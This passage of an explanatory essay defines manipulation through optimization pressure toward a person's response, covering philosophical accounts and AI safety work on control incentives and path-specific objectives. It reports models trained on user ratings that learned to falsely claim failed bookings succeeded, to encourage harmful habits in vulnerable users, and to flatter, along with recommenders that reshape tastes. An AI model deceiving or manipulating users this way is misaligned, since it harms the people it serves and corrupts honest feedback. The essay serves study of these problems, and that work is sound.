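# Defining manipulation by how hard a message was optimized for a person's response

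## What is being defined, and the terms needed

Manipulation is a kind of influence that people ordinarily distinguish from both honest argument and force. Philosophers have been trying to define it since at least the late 1970s without reaching agreement. AI safety researchers have joined them more recently, because chatbots and recommendation algorithms influence many people and their designers want to know when that influence is manipulative. Under one proposal from this field, whether a message is manipulative depends on whether the process that produced it was optimizing for a particular reaction in the reader, not on the message's content.

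Suppose a hospital volunteer writes a 100-word appeal to join the organ donor register, and everything in it is true. She writes one draft, with the facts she thinks a person deciding about donation ought to have, and mails it to the households in her town. In the next town, a campaign office has a language model write 1,024 appeals of the same length, all of them also true. A separate program predicts what share of readers would sign up after reading each one. The office mails the appeal with the highest prediction, which happens to match the volunteer's word for word.

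The coincidence is far-fetched, but it isolates the question. Readers in the two towns get the same facts in the same order, so the words would have the same effect on a given reader's attention, feelings or reasoning in either town. Anyone who thinks the selected appeal is manipulative but the single-draft appeal is not has to point to something outside the text. The obvious candidate is what the office would otherwise have sent. If a different true draft had scored higher, perhaps one that left out the fact most relevant to a hesitant reader, the office would have posted it, because its score counted only sign-ups, while the volunteer would not have. The rival definitions disagree about whether this difference, in messages nobody received, can matter to the people who did receive one.

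The *target* is the person a sender means to influence, and the *response* is whatever the target comes to believe, want, feel or do after the message. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly the process behind a message selected it for its expected effect on the response. It was high for the selected appeal and low or absent for the single-draft appeal. The *optimization account* is the view that optimization pressure toward a particular response is what makes influence manipulative. *Reason-based accounts* instead define manipulation by its effect on the target's reasoning, which it may bypass, hide from or corrupt.

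### Persuasion, coercion and deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing but she plans to do another. His reasons have not persuaded her, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten things he might try next, such as exaggerating the advantages of what he wants, making her feel guilty for preferring her own plan, or nagging her until she gives in. People commonly call all of these manipulation, although the entry acknowledges that readers will disagree about some of them and that details matter. For example, making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulative if her plan is seriously immoral.

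Manipulation is hard to define in large part because its tactics have little in common on the surface. Exaggeration gives Tonya a false picture, while nagging doesn't have to, and she is almost certain to notice the nagging.

Writers usually define manipulation by contrasting it with related kinds of influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines four kinds. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, is open about the persuader's aim, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the target's scrutiny. Coercion forcibly narrows the target's options. Deception deliberately causes a false belief. Manipulation circumvents or degrades the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias, and the study treats deception as a special case of it.

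These definitions are usable, but the one for manipulation is already a reason-based account, so adopting it would settle the dispute in advance. A more neutral starting point is that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. This leaves open whether everything between them counts as manipulation, and how manipulation relates to deception. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a test, quoted in the encyclopedia, that requires manipulation to be deceptive. Every statement in the donor appeal is true, but the appeal could still meet that requirement, because a selection of true statements can leave a false impression.

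Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe manipulation as influencing someone toward a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and add that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. The donor example shows one reason this is hard. A reader in the second town knows that somebody sent the appeal to get her to sign up, but she doesn't know that the office threw away 1,023 drafts. The wording leaves unclear whether full awareness includes knowing how the office arrived at its message.

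### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions about manipulation. The *identification question* is which forms of influence are manipulative. The *evaluation question* is whether manipulation is always wrong, and what makes it wrong when it is.

A person could consistently hold that the office manipulated its readers with the organ donation appeal and was right to do so, because the extra donors will save lives. Someone who overlooks this might conclude that neither version of the appeal can be manipulative, because it serves a good cause. In the encyclopedia's starker example, Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, an interrogator, has to find out where. If he manipulates her into revealing the location, his conduct seems justified, but it still seems to be manipulation.

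Philosophers can describe such a case in more than one way. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, there is always a moral reason against it, though other considerations may outweigh that reason, and Irving ought to prefer a non-manipulative method if he has one. If it is *prima facie* wrong, there is only a presumption against it, and when the presumption fails, no moral reason against it remains. For example, a feint in sport is trickery, but nobody has even a slight moral objection to it.

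The answers constrain each other. Someone who counts every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and who also thinks manipulation is absolutely wrong, has to conclude that only rational persuasion is ever legitimate. The optimization account faces a similar problem. Nearly everyone who revises a letter does so partly with the reader's response in mind. If any amount of optimization pressure makes a message manipulative, then manipulation is everywhere and most of it must be harmless. If only a large amount counts, or only pressure toward certain responses, defenders of the account need to say how much, or which responses.

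Harm to the target does not obviously settle either question. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm* from *outcome harm*. By their definition, every manipulative attempt involves process harm, because it fails to respect the target's deliberation. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt worked and whether the change was bad for the target. They note that the European Union's AI Act bases its prohibition on outcomes, banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

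### Optimization as search

Optimizing here means searching among options by a score. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) describes the typical procedure as constructing a candidate, finding out how good it is, trying again, and finally outputting a single choice. The most basic version is a filter, which accepts some candidates and rejects others in one pass. The campaign office filtered its 1,024 drafts this way, a method engineers call best-of-n. Natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats the filtering over many generations.

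A thing can be the product of optimization without optimizing anything itself. Demski quotes an example from earlier work on AI systems, in which a bottle cap holds water in a bottle but runs no search. Somebody else searched for a shape that would do the job. A printed appeal is like the bottle cap. Optimization pressure depends on how a message was produced, so two identical texts can have been under different amounts of it.

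The search can happen in several places, some of which leave no rejected drafts. A human writer may do it in her head, imagining how a reader will take a sentence and striking it out. This is why the example has the volunteer thinking about what readers ought to know. A professional fundraiser might write a single draft that draws on twenty years of watching which letters brought in money. A testing procedure can run the search on real people. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's interface and notifications and keeps those that raise some behavior, such as purchases or votes for a candidate.

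Training a language model on human ratings moves the search to an earlier stage. The model produces replies, people or programs rate them, and each update makes the model more likely to produce replies like the highly rated ones. After many rounds, the model may produce a strongly optimized message on its first attempt, leaving no discarded versions to find. A model can also search while composing a reply, by predicting how the target would react to several possible versions.

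Some systems steer toward a result without choosing from a list of candidates. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course as it flies and gets only one flight. He calls this *control*, as opposed to *selection*. An observer can compare the winner of a selection with the rest of the pool, but the alternatives to the missile's flight never happened, so someone has to decide which of them to count. A long conversation between a chatbot and one user looks more like the missile than the campaign office, even if the model selects among candidates for each reply.

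### Search effort and size of effect

How hard a process searched for a message is separate from how much the message changes people. In *Applying Behavioural Insights to Organ Donation*, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British government unit, reports a real trial like the donor example, which it ran in 2013. Over five weeks, 1,085,322 people who had just renewed their vehicle tax or registered for a driving license online saw one of eight pages inviting them to join the register. Of those who saw a plain request, 2.3% signed up, compared with 3.2% of those who saw the best page, which added the question "If you needed an organ transplant, would you have one?" and asked those who would to help others. Choosing among only eight pages therefore raised registrations by about two-fifths, which the team estimated at roughly 96,000 a year.

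A large effect can occur without any search. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that registrations rise greatly when donor forms make people opt out instead of opting in. An official could make that change without comparing it with any alternative. But a search through 1,024 drafts will have almost no effect if the drafts differ only in punctuation, or if the program used to predict sign-ups is inaccurate.

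Choosing a message for its expected effect can backfire. One of the eight pages combined a sentence about how many people register with a photograph of a group of people, because photographs had strengthened charity appeals in earlier work. It drew slightly fewer sign-ups than the plain request. The process that produced the page still involved some optimization pressure, because the team had chosen the photograph for its expected effect on the response. Anyone who defines manipulation by optimization has to classify such a failure by the effect the message was chosen to produce. That fits ordinary usage fairly well, since people call an attempt manipulative even when its target sees through it.

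The trial also shows that it can be hard to count candidates. The team compared eight pages, but that number understates the search, because the health service had refined similar messages for years and the team drew on earlier experiments with charitable giving and tax compliance. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring optimization by how small a set of outcomes a process reaches relative to the size of the space of possibilities. Any such measure depends on what one decides to include in that space.

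Visible tactics also don't reliably predict a message's effect. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues counted the manipulative cues in a model's messages and measured whether people changed their beliefs or behavior after talking to it. How often the model used these cues did not consistently predict how well it changed minds.

### Why designers of AI systems want a definition

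Carroll and colleagues explain how a system can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. A system trained on approval, clicks or watch time scores higher when it produces more of those responses, whether it does so by good or bad means. For example, a video recommender might learn to steer people into a long series because people who have already put hours into something tend to carry on with it.

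In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such behavior by training a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In a therapy chat setting, as few as 2% of users would give good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to recognize those users from context and encourage the habit, while behaving properly with everyone else.

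In a milder case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had become more flattering, and had also begun validating doubts and urging impulsive actions, "in ways that were not intended". The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

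Such cases are a problem for any definition of manipulation that requires intent. A person who flattered someone to win a good rating would have that intent, but here the designers did not want the flattery, and whether the model has intentions is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several possible replies: drop the requirement of intent, deny that such systems manipulate, say they manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care. The optimization account drops the requirement. It needs a search and a score, which training on human ratings supplies, and involves no claim about anyone's state of mind.

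Designers also need a definition they can apply. Bengio and colleagues report that monitoring a model's outputs for manipulation is difficult because manipulation is hard to define, and that measures against it will likely curtail useful applications such as education. The choice of definition changes what a designer would examine. A designer using a reason-based account would study messages and their effect on people's thinking, while one using the optimization account would study the score used to train the system and might find grounds for concern before the system had sent anyone a message.

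## The view that manipulation is optimization toward a person's response

Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, named one warning sign of manipulation that a designer can look for in a system's score before the system has sent any messages. It applies to AI systems instructed to make some quantity as large as possible. If the user's behavior helps determine that quantity, he wrote, the designer has "told the AI to optimize the user", probably without meaning to.

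### The user as a variable in the formula

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has to choose the policy *p* that maximizes *X*, the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. A policy is a plan for what to do and say in any situation. Whether this rule describes obedience depends on how the instructions enter the formula.

The designer presumably imagines that the user has already given an instruction, *i*. The AI then looks for

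the *p* that maximizes P(AI completes *i*, given *p*).

Here *i* is a constant. Nothing the AI does can change it, so the AI can raise its score only by getting better at the task. In practice, though, the user gives instructions while the AI is running, and what the AI says can affect what she asks for. If *I*(*p*) is the instruction she gives when the AI follows policy *p*, the AI is really looking for

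the *p* that maximizes P(AI completes *I*(*p*), given *p*).

It can now raise its score by getting an easier task.

Suppose a user is about to ask a household robot to clean the whole house before her guests arrive, which it would manage 60% of the time. If the robot first remarks that guests rarely go upstairs, there is an 80% chance that she will ask it to clean only the ground floor, which it manages 95% of the time. The remark doesn't raise the robot's score if the instruction is fixed as "the whole house", but if the instruction is a variable, the remark raises the score from 0.60 to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. A robot that maximizes the second formula will make the remark, and if it knows fifty such remarks, it will make the one that raises its score most.

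The remark may be true, and a considerate housekeeper might also make it. But the robot would have said something false or frightening instead if that had scored 0.89, because the formula includes no term for truth or for how the user wants her house to look.

Williams and colleagues' trip-booking model had a score of this kind, because the simulated user's rating was part of what training maximized. The problem is likely to be common. According to a broader entry on user manipulation at Arbital, the wiki that hosts Yudkowsky's text, many of the outcomes an artificial general intelligence might pursue will involve its users, so it will have an incentive to manipulate them unless someone prevents it. Later researchers formalized the idea as a *control incentive*, a feature of an objective that lets a system score higher by changing some variable, such as a person's state.

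Yudkowsky warned designers about where manipulation comes from, but he didn't define it. Someone could accept his warning and still think manipulation is what the system then does to the user's reasoning. The optimization account goes further and defines manipulation by the search itself.

### Stating the account

On this account, a message is manipulative toward a response to the extent that the process behind it chose the message for its expected effect on whether the target would respond that way. One can test for this by imagining that different candidate messages would produce the response, while every candidate's truth, relevance and tone stayed the same. If the process would then choose a different message, it was optimizing for the response.

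The campaign office in the organ donation example fails this test because it would switch to a different draft if it predicted that people would respond better to it. The volunteer would not change her message for that reason, so she passes.

The swap is harder to apply to a conversation because, as with the heat-seeking missile's flight, there may be no list of alternatives. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without needing such a list. The system tends to move from a wide range of starting points, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of end states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

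Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If somebody overwrites the current guess, the program corrects the new number and arrives at the same answer. A team building a house is similar. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders will put it back. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because if someone moves one, they all come to rest somewhere else.

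Suppose a salesman is trying to sell a woman a new kitchen. She says it costs too much, so he offers a payment plan. When she says she wants to ask her sister first, he mentions that the discount ends tonight. When she says she is tired, he offers to fill in the form for her. Her objections are disturbances, and after each one he steers the conversation back toward a signature. If he could have dealt equally well with dozens of other objections, the two of them form an optimizing system whose end state is a sale. By contrast, when a visitor to a donor registration stall tells the volunteer that his religion may forbid donation, she suggests that he ask his priest, and the conversation ends without a registration because of what he said.

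Flint contrasts his definition with Yudkowsky's earlier measure of optimization, which is based on how improbable the final outcome was. An improbable sale can still be due to luck. Flint's definition depends on what would have happened if the customer had objected differently, so we may learn very little from a single conversation, especially if she agrees at once.

The definition also allows for degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom by itself, but a barrier will stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over the barrier. Flint concludes that there is "a continuous gradient" of robustness and no sharp line between systems that optimize and systems that don't.

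This comparison helps with a difficulty in applying his definition to people. Some conversations would end the same way whoever was speaking, because the target corrects for what she is told. A traveler who needs to know when the last train leaves will keep checking until she has the right time, whatever a stranger on the platform tells her. Measuring how much optimization a speaker contributes therefore requires comparing the situation with and without him, as with the robot and the ball. A salesman contributes little optimization if the customer was going to buy the kitchen anyway.

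Flint would caution against expecting a neat division between the optimizer and what it optimizes. A tree grows toward its full size and recovers when someone cuts off a branch, but no part of the tree optimizes the rest. The optimization account of manipulation needs at least a rough division, because manipulation, on this account, is something a sender does to a target. The division is easy enough to draw between a salesman and his customer, but much harder to draw on a video platform where the ranking algorithm, video creators and viewers' habits all adapt to one another.

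Flint also describes *retargetability*, which is how easily a small change gives a system a different end state. If the campaign office reversed the sign of its score, the same model and prediction program would produce an equally polished appeal against donation. The volunteer would have to change her mind about donation before writing one. When a sender could switch sides this easily, the message's content probably depends more on the desired response than on the facts.

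### An adviser with no stake in the outcome

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, turns Flint's definition into a proposal for how AI should advise people. Byrnes works on the safety of possible future AI systems that resemble the human brain, and he wants them to be able to talk to people without manipulating their desires. He proposes asking whether anything in the AI is optimizing toward what the person ends up deciding or wanting. An acceptable adviser would supply relevant information and have no opinion about the result.

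Such an adviser can still change a person's desires a great deal. Suppose a woman asks an AI about a job abroad, learns that it ends after two years, and no longer wants it. The AI has not manipulated her if it would have mentioned the end date just as readily had the news made her want the job more.

Byrnes thinks this approach has "a lot going for it", partly because it fits how people ordinarily think about manipulation. In his view, people regard an action as manipulated when they trace it to someone else's will rather than the will of the person who acted. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people would naturally say that Bob got the button pressed and used you as his instrument. Bob can make his own aims the cause of your action by optimizing toward your response.

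He still rejects the proposal, because he thinks an AI cannot explain anything new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and because he doubts that manipulation has any exact definition that would help with alignment.

Several commenters on Byrnes's essay were more favorable. One would stop AI systems from optimizing for people's beliefs except in certain permitted ways, which would often be *myopic*. A myopic adviser answers the question in front of it without considering the effects of the person believing the answer. The commenter's example is an AI helping its developers write the document that specifies how it should behave. If the AI thinks the default reading of that document would turn out badly, it should leave a note explaining the worry rather than frame the discussion so that the developers end up with different wording.

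A second commenter suggests letting an AI optimize for people's understanding of its evidence and arguments but not for the conclusion they reach. If people fully understand a powerful argument and dismiss it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to get around the prejudice.

Another commenter proposes that influence is manipulative when its outcome doesn't depend on who is listening. An AI that wants everyone to choose pink ponies will adapt its arguments to a person who hates horses and to a person who only likes manly colors. It may have to model each of them in detail, but an observer could predict where both conversations will end without knowing anything about either person. Predicting the outcome of honest advice would require knowing what the person is like. The proposal is close to Flint's definition, with the differences between listeners acting as the disturbances. The commenter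 admits that it needs refining, because good advice sometimes leads different people to the same answer, as it should when they ask whether to drink bleach.

### Reasons to look behind the message

One argument for the optimization account is that manipulation seems to depend on what the manipulator does. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, makes this point against the popular view that manipulation is always hidden. He describes a car salesman who tries to sell a more expensive model by telling the buyer to imagine what colleagues will think when they see it. If manipulation had to be hidden, the salesman's pitch would not be manipulation if the buyer saw through it, even though he had behaved in the same way. Klenk finds that absurd. The optimization account avoids this result, but so can a reason-based account if it counts failed attempts to corrupt someone's reasoning as manipulation.

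The account also explains why people call such different tactics manipulation, though the Stanford Encyclopedia sorts most of them into trickery and pressure. An optimizer aimed at getting Tonya to comply would try guilt, exaggeration and nagging, and keep whichever worked. On this account, the tactics belong together because a search for compliance tends to find them. But the same search will find honest argument whenever honest argument works best, so a defender of the account has to call that manipulative too or add a further condition.

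A more practical argument is that a strong optimizer can work around rules. If designers forbid it to lie, it can tell selective truths, and if they require it to mention both sides, it can adjust the order and emphasis. Alignment researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem, and Byrnes compares his own worries about AI motivation to it. A system that isn't searching for a particular response has no reason to look for loopholes. This is a good reason for designers to avoid scoring a system by how people respond, but it would be equally good if manipulation were something else that such scoring merely tends to cause.

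Defenders of the account can also explain why unsent drafts should matter to someone who reads only the one that was sent. Readers usually assume that a writer picked her facts because they bear on the decision, and that anything she left out matters less. This assumption is right for the volunteer's readers but wrong for the office's, even though the text is the same. The office's readers are like someone relying on a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room that happens to be at 20 degrees. The reading is correct, but the person relying on it is worse off than they think. This is probably the most persuasive argument for the account, but it locates the problem in what readers can reasonably infer, and a defender of a reason-based account could accept all of it.

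The emphasis on aims also separates manipulation from incompetence. Some alignment researchers similarly call a system *malign* if it optimizes for something bad, but not if it does damage by accident. An adviser who forgets to mention a serious risk may mislead a client as badly as one who omits it to sway the client's decision, but only the second is manipulative on the optimization account.

### Versions of the account

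People who accept the general idea can still disagree about particular cases, because they can fill in its details differently.

People who hold this view may treat manipulation as yes-or-no or as a matter of degree. An adviser with no opinion about the outcome meets a yes-or-no standard. By that standard, the volunteer would be manipulating her readers if she deleted one sentence because it might put them off registering. On Flint's gradient, she would be manipulating them very slightly, which sounds more reasonable. The commenter who favors myopic advice also seems to think in degrees, since they would sometimes let an AI act on the further consequences of people's beliefs, provided it did so openly and "without much optimization pressure". But if manipulation is a matter of degree, a regulator or designer who wants to prohibit it has to choose a threshold, and the account doesn't supply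 one.

They may also disagree about whose optimization counts. Imagine that an insurance company tries out ten chatbots, none of them trained to sell anything, and keeps the one whose customers buy the most insurance. This chatbot may have no preference about whether anyone buys, but the company selected it for its effect on customers. Byrnes asks about optimization in the AI, so the chatbot doesn't seem manipulative under his formulation. The same might be true of a model that flatters people only because training on their ratings left it with the habit. Both would be manipulative under a version that counts every process behind a message.

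The wider version is more plausible, because otherwise a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by using a search to select messages for their effect and having a model that wasn't itself optimizing for a response deliver them. But it is hard to know how far to extend the definition. Proverbs and sermons may have survived partly because they moved people, and someone who repeats a proverb to a friend is not obviously manipulating him.

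The account must still specify which responses count. Yudkowsky's example concerns the user's actions, specifically the instructions she gives. Byrnes's formulation is about what she decides or wants, while the commenters are mostly concerned with what she believes. Restricting the account to desires and decisions would permit an AI to optimize people's beliefs, but Byrnes points out that beliefs and desires are entangled. An AI could get the woman in the earlier example to turn down the job abroad by choosing which facts about the job she came to believe.

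It also matters how specific the response is. The campaign office could score its drafts by how many readers record *any* decision about donation, yes or no. It would still be optimizing strongly for a response, but it would leave the decision to the reader. Most people would probably object to this much less. The account is therefore more plausible if it covers only pressure toward one answer to a question that is the target's to decide.

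### Philosophers on the manipulator's attitude

Several philosophers have described manipulators in terms that sound like optimization, although none of the descriptions below mentions a search. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes three of them.

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver wrote in 1992 that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer mainly wants to "procure or engineer the needed assent" rather than to convince the other person in good faith that an action fits her own rational assessment of the outcomes. He does this by putting calculated pressure on whatever parts of her motivation he thinks he can manipulate. The campaign office does something close to engineering assent. But Kligman and Culver also require pressure, and a short factual letter about organ donation may not exert any.

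Claudia Mills comes closer in a 1995 paper. She writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ...", and that a bad reason may work as well as a good one or better. This fairly describes the office's prediction program, which ranks arguments by how many sign-ups they will produce. But Mills's definition of manipulation is narrower, because it requires the manipulator to knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. If every reason in the selected appeal is good, the office is not manipulating anyone by her definition, even though it has the attitude she describes.

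In a 2003 paper, Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in Aristotle's sense, with an opposing vice of deficiency. The manipulative person goes too far in trying to influence others, or does it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. A person with the opposite vice does too little to influence others, such as a host who lets a drunken guest drive home without saying anything. Baron's view supports treating manipulation as a matter of degree, since it implies that some effort to influence people is right.

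One objection in the encyclopedia is that her view covers too much. If a man keeps offering a woman rational arguments after she has told him they are unwelcome, he is trying too hard to influence her, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. The optimization account can explain why, at least if he keeps repeating the arguments he believes are sound. He would be manipulating her if he started choosing arguments by how quickly they wore her down.

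In later work (2014), Baron says manipulation can consist of aiming to get another person to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. She adds that the manipulator may be unaware of this aim.

Klenk builds this sort of recklessness into his definition of manipulation as "careless influence". A manipulator uses some method to get the target to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to the target any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk imagines the manipulator reasoning, perhaps unconsciously, that he would have chosen the method even if it had not revealed those reasons.

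A manipulator may know that the target has excellent reasons to do what the manipulator wants. Parents, for example, often care about a small child's good but choose whatever is most likely to get the child to do what they want. Klenk counts this as manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible. He also accepts that his definition makes much commerce manipulative, because sellers don't usually aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them. He thinks an action is either manipulative or not, and only its wrongness comes in degrees.

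Klenk applies the definition to notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. He asks whether the designers would still have sent the notifications if these had shown users no reason to meditate. If so, perhaps because notifications increase use of the app, the notifications are manipulative. (His paper prints the answers to this test the wrong way round, but the definition makes clear which he intends.) His test closely resembles the swap test for optimization, but it varies whether the message reveals reasons rather than whether it produces the response.

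A manipulator can be careless in this sense and still plan carefully. The main example in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) is Iago, who persuades Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Iago plans every step, and his only negligence is that he doesn't care about Othello's reasons except as a way to make him act. Klenk compares this attitude to bullshit as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. Unlike a liar, who wants to communicate something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

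Klenk's definition is harder to apply to machines. In 2021 he suggested that most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone reasons, so they might in principle be unable to influence anyone without manipulation. Current language models discuss reasons fluently, which weakens the premise, but people still disagree about whether a model can *aim* to reveal a reason to somebody. The optimization account avoids that question because it doesn't require intent.

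### Careless without searching, and searching without carelessness

Iago and the original campaign office are indifferent to the target's reasons and search thoroughly for what will work. Either feature can occur without the other, and then Klenk's definition and the optimization account differ on whether the case counts as manipulation.

A father wants his daughter to put on her coat, so he tells her that Grandma will cry if she doesn't. It is the first thing that comes to mind, and he has nothing else ready if it fails. He would have said it whether or not it gave her any reason to wear a coat, so he is manipulating her by Klenk's definition. He expects the remark to work, which is enough for a strict yes-or-no version of the optimization account, but a version that measures degree would put him near zero because he did almost no optimizing. Most people would call this a clear case of manipulation,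 though a trivial one. A defender of the account could reply that the father picked up a phrase that generations of parents had found effective, so the search took place long before he spoke. But this reply raises the same problem as proverbs do, since nearly everything people say has some such history.

For the opposite case, suppose the campaign office now asks a transplant surgeon and a critic of the donor register to agree on the considerations, on both sides, that a reader ought to weigh. It rejects every draft that omits one of them or explains it badly, generates drafts until 1,024 have passed, and mails the one with the highest predicted sign-ups. The office is no longer careless, since it would not have mailed a draft that failed to show readers their reasons. But it has still searched as many acceptable drafts as before for the same response, and it can still gain sign-ups through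 the order of the points and the warmth of the phrasing. On the optimization account, the letter is about as manipulative as the original.

Klenk's wording leaves some doubt about whether this second letter is manipulative. Under his 2021 test, which is whether the sender would have used the method even if it had not revealed the target's reasons, the office is not manipulating its readers. In his 2022 chapter, a manipulator is someone who ultimately chooses a method because it is effective and not because it reveals reasons, and the office chose among the 1,024 acceptable drafts by effectiveness. If concern for reasons only has to rule out bad drafts, then an office with enough computing power can push readers quite hard without manipulating them. If it also has to govern the final choice, then the second letter is manipulative under Klenk's definition too, and the two views differ mainly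 over people like the father, who hardly search.

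## Causal models of an AI system's incentive to change people

The household robot's formula is short enough for a designer to see what is wrong with it. In a larger system, it can be hard to tell whether changing the user would raise the score. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) showed how to check by drawing a diagram.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* has three types of node. A decision node is a choice the system makes, a utility node is something it maximizes, and a chance node is any other relevant variable, such as a person's mood. An arrow between two variables usually means that one directly affects the other. Arrows into a decision node instead show what information the system has when it chooses.

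One of their examples is an algorithm that recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. The choice of posts is the decision node, and clicks are the utility node. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on posts that interest them. Another path runs from posts to the user's opinions and then to clicks, because posts can change what she thinks and therefore what she clicks on. The designers want the algorithm to match posts to her interests, not to feed her polarizing posts until her clicks are easy to predict.

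A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. The test compares the expected score under an optimal policy with the expected score under the same policy when the variable takes the value it would have had under some other decision. The system has the incentive if the two scores differ for every optimal policy.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. For manipulation, the path to look for is

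system's action → person's state → reward.

Some variables would be useful to control, but the algorithm cannot affect them. For example, the opinions a user held before she opened the app affect her clicks, so the algorithm would score higher if it could choose them. But no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions, so the algorithm has no control incentive over them.

Suppose a video service recommends one video today and another tomorrow, and its reward each time is the probability that the user watches. Today it can show her video A, a nature documentary of the kind she already likes, or video B, the first episode of a lurid crime serial. Showing A gives a reward of 0.6 and leaves her tastes unchanged, so the best reward available tomorrow is also 0.6. Showing B gives a reward of only 0.5, but she develops a taste for crime serials, which raises tomorrow's best reward to 0.9. The totals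 are 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B, so a system that maximizes its total reward over both days shows B.

We can check for a control incentive by keeping the choice of B but supposing that the user's tastes had stayed as A would have left them. The total falls from 1.4 to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Her changed tastes are worth 0.3 to the system, so it has a control incentive over them. It would have no such incentive if it counted only today's reward. Carroll and colleagues likewise argue that recommenders in general have more opportunities to manipulate the further ahead they optimize.

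A missing path in the diagram rules out a control incentive, but a path shows only that one is possible. If the serial had changed what the user liked without making her any easier to please, the arrows would be the same, but the system would gain nothing by changing her. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their diagrams can't be used to compare the strength of two incentives. Their analysis covers one decision at a time, so an analyst has to assume a policy for later decisions. In the example, the assumption is that tomorrow the service will pick the best video for whatever tastes the user has by then.

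### Why an incentive is not yet manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes on which definitions of manipulation differ. The first is *incentives*, meaning whether changing a person would increase the system's reward during training. *Intent* is whether the system acts on that incentive through something like planning. *Covertness* is how unaware the person is of what the system is trying to change in them, and *harm* is whether the influence leaves them worse off.

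An incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never act on it. The video service will not learn to show B if it has too little data about people who watched crime serials, or if training stops too early. An incentive is also not necessary. A system with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance, though this is very unlikely. More realistically, a language model might pick up manipulative phrases from novels and web pages because its training rewarded accurate imitation, regardless of their effect on readers. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause much of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice, so incentives are worth removing even if they aren't part of the definition.

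For the optimization account, this means a designer can't determine optimization pressure from a causal diagram. The diagram can show a control incentive that comes from the system's objective, but the pressure depends on the process that produced a particular message. A recommender that never discovered B has an incentive to change the user's tastes but has put no pressure on them.

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent is too broad, because a system that is still trying actions at random may do something covert and harmful once and never repeat it. But including intent requires a way to measure it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. If a person knows about the influence, they would call it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't. But the pitch of Klenk's car salesman still seems manipulative when the buyer sees through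 it and is free to walk away.

To avoid arguing about which changes are harmful, some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a system that chooses the order of math exercises to help students learn. Such a system has a control incentive over what students believe, which it needs to be useful.

### Removing the reward for changing someone

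Everitt and colleagues suggest fixing the post recommender by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The recommender then gains nothing by changing her opinions. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on, and its predictions aren't influenced by the effects of posts she saw earlier.

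Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed this idea into a general method for any part of the world that they call *delicate*. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a suitable reward for and easy to damage through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may not know which beliefs their users ought to hold, and may think it wrong to choose, but they can still try to ensure that the system has no incentive to change them.

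A *path-specific objective* gives an action credit only for effects that reach the reward along permitted paths. The designer first picks a default action and estimates what the delicate state would be if the system took it. The system then scores each possible action *a* by

the reward from *a*, with the delicate state as the default action would have left it.

Everything else responds to *a* as usual. If the video service's default is to show A, it computes tomorrow's reward as though the user's tastes had not shifted:

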